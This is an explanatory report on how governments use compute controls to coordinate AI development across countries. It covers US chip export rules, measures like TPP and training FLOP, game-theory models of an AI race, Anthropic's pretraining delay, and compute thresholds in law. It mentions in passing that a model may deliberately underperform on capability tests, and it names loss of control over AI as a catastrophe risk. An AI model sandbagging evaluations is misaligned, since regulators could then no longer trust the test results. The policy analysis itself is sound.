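# Using controls on computing power to coordinate AI development between countries

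## What compute controls are and why governments use them

Compute controls are government restrictions on the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means both that power and the chips that supply it. A government may forbid firms to sell AI chips to certain foreign buyers, to sell the machines that make such chips, or to rent out chips over a network. It may also impose requirements on training an AI system with more than a set amount of compute, or ban such training. The United States has relied mostly on restricting chip sales. In October 2022 it barred firms from selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and it has revised the rules repeatedly since, most recently in November 2026. The European Union has instead based its rules on the amount of compute used in training.

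The American controls began as an attempt to slow a rival, especially its armed forces. Many writers on AI safety want several countries to use the same tool to limit how fast they all develop AI. Whether that is realistic depends on whether compute controls can coordinate the pace of development across countries or only change who is ahead. It also depends on who gets permission to train and run larger systems, and who can enforce a refusal.

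### Why AI needs so many chips

The AI models at issue are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, computers pass text, images or other data through the network, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. Running a model, or inference, uses the finished weights to answer a request. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the compute that a training run needs depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of passes over that data.

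Training a model takes far more compute than producing one answer, but most AI chips are used to run models, a process called inference, because a popular service has to answer millions of people. Amazon's cloud business once said inference made up 90% of its workload. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving it to the public takes thousands, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands, connected by fast networking inside a data centre. Ordinary processors are unsuitable because neural networks consist mostly of simple multiplications. AI chips, which descend from graphics processors, can do huge numbers of these at the same time.

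Developers buy this much hardware because training with more compute has produced better models. Researchers have measured patterns across many models, called "scaling laws", in which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as its size, data and compute grow. These patterns are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing about 350 million-fold in 13 years, while the computing power that a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Better chips therefore explain a small part of the growth. The rest came from buying more chips, so a developer who cannot buy them will struggle to keep up.

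### FLOP, FLOP/s and total processing performance

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total work in a training run, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measure the speed of a chip or cluster. The difference is like that between distance and speed, and careless writing about AI policy often confuses the two.

US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, but those numbers are less precise, so a chip's speed means little without the bit length.

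The H100, an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, shows how this works. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk indicating that the figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a guide to the chips in its own cluster, speeds without sparsity are half as high. The export rules use the speed without sparsity, so the H100's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, which gives the same TPP (1,979 × 8).

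These figures also show why training is an industrial activity. A run of 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take a single H100 about 3,200 years at its full 16-bit speed. Twenty thousand H100s could in principle finish in two months, but real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

### The case for compute as the point of control

In 2018, Tim Hwang drew attention to the role of hardware in AI governance, but the general argument for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry and colleagues. They argue that compute is easier to govern than any other input to AI because outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, anyone can count it, and few firms make it.

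Large AI data centres are easy to detect because of their scale. In early 2024, a large AI cluster used as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and filled a building the size of several football fields, and sites have grown a great deal since. These buildings need permits, a grid connection and cooling plant, and most are visible in satellite images. A determined state could still hide one underground or inside another factory, and an inspector cannot tell from a picture of the roof whether the machines below are training a model or serving web pages. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many small sites, so there may be no giant building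 to find.

Withholding computing power works because a chip is a physical object with limited capacity. Whoever holds it can unplug it, and others can't use the capacity that one user is taking up. Data and algorithms are harder to withhold because once someone publishes or leaks them, others can copy them for free and nobody can recall the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A trained model has the same weakness, since a thief who copies the weights has the model.

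Chips are mass-produced, with published speeds and known memory, so it is simple to calculate how much computing a given number of them could do. It is harder to establish how much they have actually done. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in a note that methods for measuring training compute are not fully standardised, and the gap remained two years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on figures that developers or cloud firms report themselves, with no independent technical check.

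One Taiwanese company produces most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that one Dutch company builds. A government with influence over either company can affect supply everywhere. This could change as the industry does. Ansari sees the opportunity to use this influence as already shrinking, and warns that the technical checks a treaty would need may take about as long to develop as the opportunity lasts.

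Skilled people, the remaining ingredient, are a poor target for control. There is no good measure of talent (citation counts favour older researchers and some fields over others), and a free country should rarely tell engineers what to think about or whom to work with. Sastry and colleagues grade the ingredients of AI on their four properties, and rate compute "high" on all four but data, algorithms and talent "high" on none. These grades are the judgement of people arguing for compute as a target, but it is hard to see which of them a critic would reverse.

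Most product regulation deals with harmful uses, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for governments to regulate the inputs to AI. First, regulators cannot find every copy of a model once copies have spread, because each needs so little hardware. Second, a model may do harm out of proportion to how widely it is used, since it needs to produce a design for a pathogen only once. A rule that takes effect before or during training avoids both problems. However, compute controls do little about a finished model whose weights are public, or about a small specialised model that is dangerous despite needing little compute to train. And as algorithms improve, a given capability needs less compute, so a fixed limit permits more capable models each year.

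The case for compute controls is mainly about feasibility. It establishes that a state with the right suppliers can detect, measure and deny access to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the possible uses of these controls, but they present it as an option to examine and say they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable. They also list drawbacks, including intrusion on privacy, leaks of commercially sensitive information and the concentration of power in whoever allocates the compute.

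### Four kinds of control

Controls on chip sales are the oldest and most developed compute controls. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips based on their technical performance, leaving most consumer products unaffected. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that the rule also covered chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, gave this explanation when it revised the rule a year later.

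Controls on chip-making equipment work more slowly than controls on chips but have a broader effect. A country that cannot import chips has a strong reason to make its own, and equipment controls are meant to prevent that. Their effect builds up over years because they limit the chips a country can make in the future and don't affect those it already owns.

Remote access was long an obvious gap in the controls. A company in Beijing that could not buy an H100 could rent time on one in another country. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo on the state of the rules in January 2026, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. BIS issued a rule against such access on November 15, 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing the loophole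 that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips remotely. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule applies to sales of chips to third-party data centres abroad, so the government regulates chip rental indirectly, through the hardware licence.

That rule uses unusual terminology. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips", whereas BIS's January rule used "artificial intelligence". The wording changed because of an executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the old term with the new one. Both terms refer to the same technology. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, and some federal agencies still say AI, according to *Trump's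 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

Limits on the size of training runs regulate how owners use their chips without restricting where the chips are. Existing law imposes duties on developers but does not ban large runs. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks once training passes 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Proposed treaties go further and would forbid runs above an agreed size. Such a ban would come closest to directly limiting the pace of development, but it would also be the hardest control to verify, because inspectors would need to know what the chips did as well as where they are.

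### Licences, exemptions and end-use controls

A licence is a government's permission for a particular export that the rules would otherwise prohibit. An exemption (a "license exception" in American rules) lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the exporter and the buyer meet conditions set in advance. An end-use control requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with an item, such as build a supercomputer, even if the item would not need one for another purpose.

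How much a licensing rule restricts exports depends largely on how officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of one class of chip, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. In return, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China, Russia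 and six other places. The bureau expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

Governments can use exemptions from export controls to reward good conduct. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law firm's summary of a January 2025 BIS rule, describes a scheme that would have kept advanced chips and models available to companies and countries that agreed to security measures. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, so the largest American attempt at this approach was never tested.

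## Deciding what the control is meant to achieve

Chip controls can serve different purposes, and governments seldom say which they intend. A ban on selling chips to China might be meant to keep China behind in AI, to make Chinese buyers accept conditions, or to bring China into an agreement under which the United States would slow down too. A rule that serves one of these purposes can hinder another.

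### Denial, conditional access and mutual limits

Denial means keeping a rival behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the American policy as a "high fence around a small yard". *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains that the idea was to cut off only advanced technology with military relevance and let other trade with China continue. *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, a paper from the conservative think tank American Compass, goes further and proposes banning sales of advanced AI chips or chip-making equipment to any entity based in China. Denial succeeds if the gap between the two countries lasts or widens, even if both are speeding up. It requires nothing of the other side, and designers should expect that side to resist by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and learning to make its own.

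Conditional access means supplying chips in return for security or good conduct. The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce took this approach. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a version of the rule's country tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage. Conditional access succeeds if buyers accept the conditions and keep to them. They will do so only while American chips are worth more to them than the freedom they give up, and only if they believe the seller would stop deliveries if they broke the conditions.

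According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a related argument to President Trump, that the United States gains more if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. But this dependence is useful as leverage only if the US government asks for something in return, and in August 2025 it asked for a share of the revenue. Under the deal described in *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026), Nvidia and its competitor AMD could resume some sales to China if they gave 15% of the revenue to the US Treasury, down from the 20% Trump first demanded. Paying this share does not restrict how Chinese buyers use the chips.

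Mutual limits restrict every party, including the one that wrote them. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss such limits in their September talks. Success would mean that the best models improve more slowly everywhere, whether or not the gap between countries changes. The other side has to keep to the limit and let outsiders check that it does. Of the three aims, this is the only one that coordinates the pace of development, and it requires the most from a rival.

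### Why two countries might race

A simple game with invented numbers shows when a rival might agree to hold back. Two equal countries, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back. Being ahead is worth 10 points, being level is worth 5 and being behind is worth 0. Racing also brings a risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, which would take 100 points from both countries no matter which one caused it. Suppose both believe this risk is 2% if one country races and 3% if both do. A country that races alone expects 10 − 2 = 8, while its rival expects 0 − 2 = −2. If both race, each expects 5 − 3 = 2. The table gives A's payoff first.

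| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | −2, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, −2 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing instead of 5, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of −2. B is in the same position. Both countries racing is therefore the only equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Yet each would get 5 instead of 2 if they both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

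The result depends on what the countries believe about the risk and how much winning is worth. In the next table, the risk is always 50% higher when both countries race, and each figure is one country's payoff.

| Believed risk if one country races | Value of being ahead / behind | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 / 0 | 5 | 8 | −2 | 2 | Both race |
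| 6% | 10 / 0 | 5 | 4 | −6 | −4 | Both hold back, or both race |
| 12% | 10 / 0 | 5 | −2 | −12 | −13 | Both hold back |
| 6% | 12 / −2 | 5 | 6 | −8 | −4 | Both race |
| 6% | 7 / 3 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −4 | Both hold back |

With the original prize, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once the believed risk passes 5%, because racing alone is then worth less than 5. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium until the risk passes 10%. Between 5% and 10%, either outcome can last. Each country would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but holding back alone is the worst result it can get, so inspections help most in this range. At 2%, reassurance is useless because each country would race even if it knew the other was holding back.

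A penalty could still work at 2%. Racing alone gains a country 3 points over mutual restraint, so the threat of losing chip supplies worth more than 3 points would make restraint stable. But this threat works only against the country that buys the chips. China could not punish the United States in the same way, so an agreement would need another way to deter the United States from racing.

The last two rows show what happens when the payoffs from winning or losing the race change. If being ahead brings a little more and being behind hurts a little more, restraint at 6% breaks down. If the loser shares in the benefits, holding back is the best choice even against a rival that races.

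### The moratorium model of May 2026

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues develop a fuller version of this game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, usually defined as AI far beyond human ability, can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

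In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and one of them eventually wins. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, and if it paused there is none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe costs both states *C*. A state's expected payoff is

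P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *s* is the chance that its own system is safe and *r* the chance that its rival's is. Each is 0.85 for a state that races and 1 for a state that pauses.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ is an uncertainty term. Racing against a state that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to the lead, so with σ at 0.1, a racer has an 82% chance of beating an equal rival that pauses. A safe win is worth 1 and losing control is worth −*C*. When the winner takes everything, two equal states that both pause expect 0.5 each, while one that races alone expects about 0.695 − 0.123*C*. Racing alone is therefore the better choice until *C* reaches about 1.6.

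The paper presents such thresholds as graphs. Its formulas give these values:

| Setting | Mutual pause is stable if *C* is above | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but a smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader has a 73% chance of winning | 2.8 | 4.3 |
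| Leader has a 95% chance of winning | 3.9 | never stable |

Roussel and colleagues name four "worlds". When the states are equal (first row), both race if the cost of catastrophe, *C*, is below 1.6 ("Preemption"), and both pause if it is above 8.9 ("Safe Harmony"). Between those values, either outcome can last ("Trust"). The fourth world, "Subversion", occurs only when one state has a large lead. In the last row, the leader pauses at almost any value of *C*, but the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.9.

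Anyone who takes human extinction seriously might set *C* far above 9, and the model would then predict a pause without a treaty. But that prediction depends on an odd definition of "pause", in which a state that pauses keeps developing AI slowly and safely, and still has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races. If a pausing state could never win, mutual racing would remain an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe, because a state that stopped alone would give up the prize without reducing the 15% risk. A moratorium that shut down data centres would be closer to that case. It would still be stable between equal states if both joined and *C* was at least about 2.3, but fear of catastrophe alone would not lead them to join.

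The uncertainty term is also doubtful. In the paper, σ represents uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, yet the formulas always produce a winner. In practice σ acts as luck, so the third row means that a race decided partly by luck is less worth running. The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers, and a government may believe the risk is lower. At 5%, two equal states need a *C* of 2.9 before a mutual pause is stable.

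Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor making one choice, and that both states face the same, known cost. They also argue that perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes since 2023. Their evidence includes the US executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force. Stronger support came in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development (Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). The model does refute the claim that self-interested states must always race. But it takes states' beliefs as given, so it can't show whether Washington and Beijing fear a catastrophe enough for a pause to hold.

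### Does denial buy time or waste it?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, is the best-known defender of denial as a route to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, would greatly reduce the risk. Export controls protect the American lead, and a country with a lead has room to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the international part of the plan as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei also asks Congress for three bills on the subject.

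In the second essay, Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could use up its whole lead and still fall short of the two years this plan calls for. Either the controls must widen the gap a good deal, or China must slow down as well. Lifland (2026) concludes that China must slow down, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and would reverse the plan's order. The United States would first pause AI research and development, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. In Lifland's view, it should resume and try to slow China down only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and even then it should develop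 AI as slowly as it can without losing.

Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to hold back China's progress by denying it computing power unless both sides accept limits. This is a better argument for controls than the hope that the US will use a lead wisely, but it only works if Washington is willing to lift the controls. The permanent ban that American Compass wants would leave Washington with nothing to offer China in return for accepting limits.

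The moratorium model gives some support to both sides. Between equals, a mutual pause is stable once fear of catastrophe (*C*) passes 1.6. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning, the threshold rises to 2.8, because the laggard gains less from a pause that preserves its disadvantage. A lead therefore makes agreement harder when fear is moderate. When fear is high, a lead helps, because the leader would rather pause even alone, and mutual racing stops being stable at 4.3 instead of 8.9. Denial also makes the rivals more hostile, which in this model means a larger advantage for the winner and so a stronger reason to race.

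Chinese reactions suggest that hostility is a real drawback. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, which is a fair description of the plan. One could reply that Beijing would oppose chip controls whatever their purpose, so its protests reveal little about what it would sign. In September 2026, with controls in force, the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. This is some evidence that denying China chips doesn't rule out all cooperation, though a hotline requires neither country to give up anything.

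Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a lead in AI disappears too quickly to justify dropping safety rules, and that racing for one reduces international coordination to empty declarations. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But a government can deny chips to a rival and also regulate its own companies strictly, which is roughly what Amodei proposes. Abiri's argument therefore counts against denial mainly where leaders use the race as a reason not to regulate their own developers, as the Trump administration did when it scrapped the 2023 reporting order but kept chip controls.

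A more practical objection to denial is that it may not hold a rival back much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to give the United States more time, because of smuggling and because developers such as China's DeepSeek get more out of fewer chips. It accepts, however, that controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources. Controls could slow a rival even if they don't stop it from releasing a good model, and how much they have slowed China is an empirical question.

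On balance, denying a rival computing power can help cooperation if the leading country also slows its own AI development and tells the rival what would get the controls lifted. The United States made neither commitment when it imposed its 2022 controls. They were therefore a plan for staying ahead, and China had good reason to see them that way.

### What one company's restraint achieved

Anthropic once promised to stop scaling up if its safeguards were not ready, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported in February 2026 that it had dropped the pledge. By June, the company was saying that a pause by one firm would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

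On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and to protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment projects. The essay calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

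Anthropic's pause looks much less significant as a way to slow AI. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff and existing models can keep finding improvements for that run. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between models, which outsiders cannot rule out.

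Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This commitment drew less notice but may matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

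All these figures come from one group's model of the future, so the exact number of days deserves little weight. The reason for the small effect is more persuasive. A developer that postpones a large training run keeps its chips and can use them for experiments. A compute control meant to slow development would therefore have to limit experiments as well as the final training run, and apply to competitors too. Anthropic's delay may still achieve its stated purpose, which was better security and alignment for one model.

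### Testing each feature of a rule

A designer can work out what a control is for by asking what the other side could do to make each of its restrictions unnecessary. If a buyer can remove a restriction by meeting a condition, it serves conditional access. If nothing the other side does will remove it, it serves denial. A restriction serves mutual limits only if the government that wrote it accepts a comparable one at home.

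The January 2026 American rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200 combines several aims. Customer screening and the listing of remote users are security conditions that a careful buyer can meet. The cap on shipments to China serves denial, because good conduct does not raise it. The promise not to delay American orders protects American customers, and the 25% tariff on the chips raises money. None of these features limits what an American company may train, so the rule does not advance mutual limits. A government that wanted mutual limits would have to limit what its own developers may train and state what China must do for the cap to rise.

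## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

A rule to limit AI development could cap the total computation used in a training run, the speed of a single chip, the combined speed of a cluster (many chips wired together to work as one computer), the speed of a chip's memory, or the number of chips a firm may hold. These quantities are related, but limits on them fail in different ways, and a rule that caps the wrong one may have little effect even if everyone obeys it.

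### Converting chips into training compute

One formula links the hardware to the training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice. Take 10,000 H100s at about 10^15 FLOP/s each, with 40% utilisation, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds):

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

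This run would pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 after 29 days and 10^26 after 289 days. A tenth of the chips could do the same work in ten times as long, so a cap on cluster size limits total computation only if there is also a limit on time.

Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the machines. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 operations (FLOP) per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers can calculate this before they start training. An inspector can compare this estimate with the one from the machines, and a large mismatch would need explaining.

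### Five quantities a rule can limit

| Quantity | Who can observe it, and when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | The developer, before and after the run; a cloud provider, roughly, during it | Depends on honest reports; better methods get more from each operation |
| Speed of one chip | Anyone with the data sheet, before sale | Buyers use more chips; designers aim just below the limit |
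| Combined speed of a cluster | The owner or cloud provider, once it is built; outsiders, roughly, from its power use | Owners split work between sites; the figure does not separate training from inference |
| Memory bandwidth | Anyone with the data sheet, before sale | Matters more for some tasks than others; buyers can add chips |
| Number of chips | The manufacturer and seller, at production and sale | Newer chips do more work; smuggled chips escape the count |

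Of these measures, total training FLOP tracks what a model can do most closely, but it is the hardest for an outsider to check. Cloud providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power they draw. Ansari reports that software can use such signals to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the method against customers who disguise their work. Companies that run their own chips also have no billing records.

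Chip speed suits export controls because an official can check it before a shipment leaves, without knowing what the buyer will train. But the official cannot control how many permitted chips the buyer combines.

The revoked US order of 2023 also required cloud firms to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster test can apply before anyone starts a training run, which is useful to inspectors, but it also covers clusters that only answer customers' requests.

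Chips are simple to count, but a limit on their number allows more computing power as the chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed had doubled about every 1.43 years. At that rate, a fixed allowance of 1,000 new chips would provide about 1.6 times as much computing power each year as the year before. A designer can fix this by counting in "H100 equivalents", which limits the chips' combined speed rather than their number.

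### The chips made to fit the rules

The US export rules show what happens when a company designs chips around a legal limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security set two tests in October 2022, and a chip was restricted only if it met both. One was a processing speed of at least 4,800 in the measure that later became TPP. The other set a limit of 600 gigabytes per second for the links between chips, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Fast links matter because the chips in a large training run constantly exchange results.

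Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically the same chips as the A100 and H100 with slower links (the H800 was also slower at high-precision scientific calculation). The slower links were enough to exempt the new chips because the rule covered only chips that met both tests. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and rewrote its training software to make up for the slower links.

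In October 2023, BIS closed this route. It dropped the link test, made TPP sufficient on its own, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could have divided a fast chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the limits as they stood in January 2025:

| Tier | A chip falls in the tier if it has |
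|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia designed a chip to fit these limits too. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370, just under 2,400, and is large enough to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia's earlier redesign, the H800, did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100, but the H20 has only about 15% of an H100's TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one Nvidia could export under the 2025 limits.

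A limit works well when a chipmaker can get under it only by giving up the capability the government wants to restrict. The limit on link speed worked poorly because Nvidia could reduce link speed without giving up much, and software could partly compensate. The limit on TPP worked well for training but less well for inference, because a chip generating text has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly and is often idle until they arrive. The H20 had faster memory than a standard H100, so it was better at running models than its TPP suggests.

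Memory has also become scarcer relative to arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double, over twice as long as 16-bit arithmetic speed. In 2024 BIS began restricting exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need, with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. That control does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor. The January 2026 rule on chips such as the H200 limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

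Even if the metric is good, a government can weaken the control by raising the limit. After the US government agreed to H200 exports, the gap in TPP fell from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, about what it had been under the 2022 rule.

### Training thresholds in law

Laws on AI developers use total training FLOP instead. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold does not pose this risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of users.

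California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold but requires incident reports within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

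None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before training, so a company that exceeds a threshold may go on to a training run ten times as large. The thresholds slow development only by the time that testing and paperwork take.

### Is compute a good enough proxy for danger?

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that regulators should use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then decide on safeguards by testing what each model can do. They concede that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk. Scaling laws link compute to a model's error, but error is only loosely linked to abilities, and abilities are only loosely linked to risk.

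They argue that compute suits a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. Tests are also expensive and easier to cheat, since a developer may choose flattering ones or a model may deliberately underperform. Runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. They estimate that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing time and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

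In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) takes nearly the opposite view and expects the existing thresholds to fail. Hooker points out that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number, and that small models keep overtaking large ones. On one public leaderboard, the best average score by a model with at most 13 billion weights rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat the older BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

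Regulators must also decide what to count. Some models consist of many specialist parts, of which only a few are used for any given request, and the rules did not specify whether to count the training of all the parts or only the active ones. Other products combine several models, none of which would cross the threshold alone. The US order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker notes that a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total. At least one model had already used six times as much computing power as that threshold, and it did not seem more dangerous than its predecessors.

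Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misses the purpose of a first filter. That is a fair answer to some of these points, because false alarms are acceptable if they lead only to a test that the developer then passes. Hooker also mostly compares newer models with older ones. These comparisons show that a given amount of compute produces more capable models every year, which Heim and Koessler accept, but they don't show that compute makes little difference among models built at the same time.

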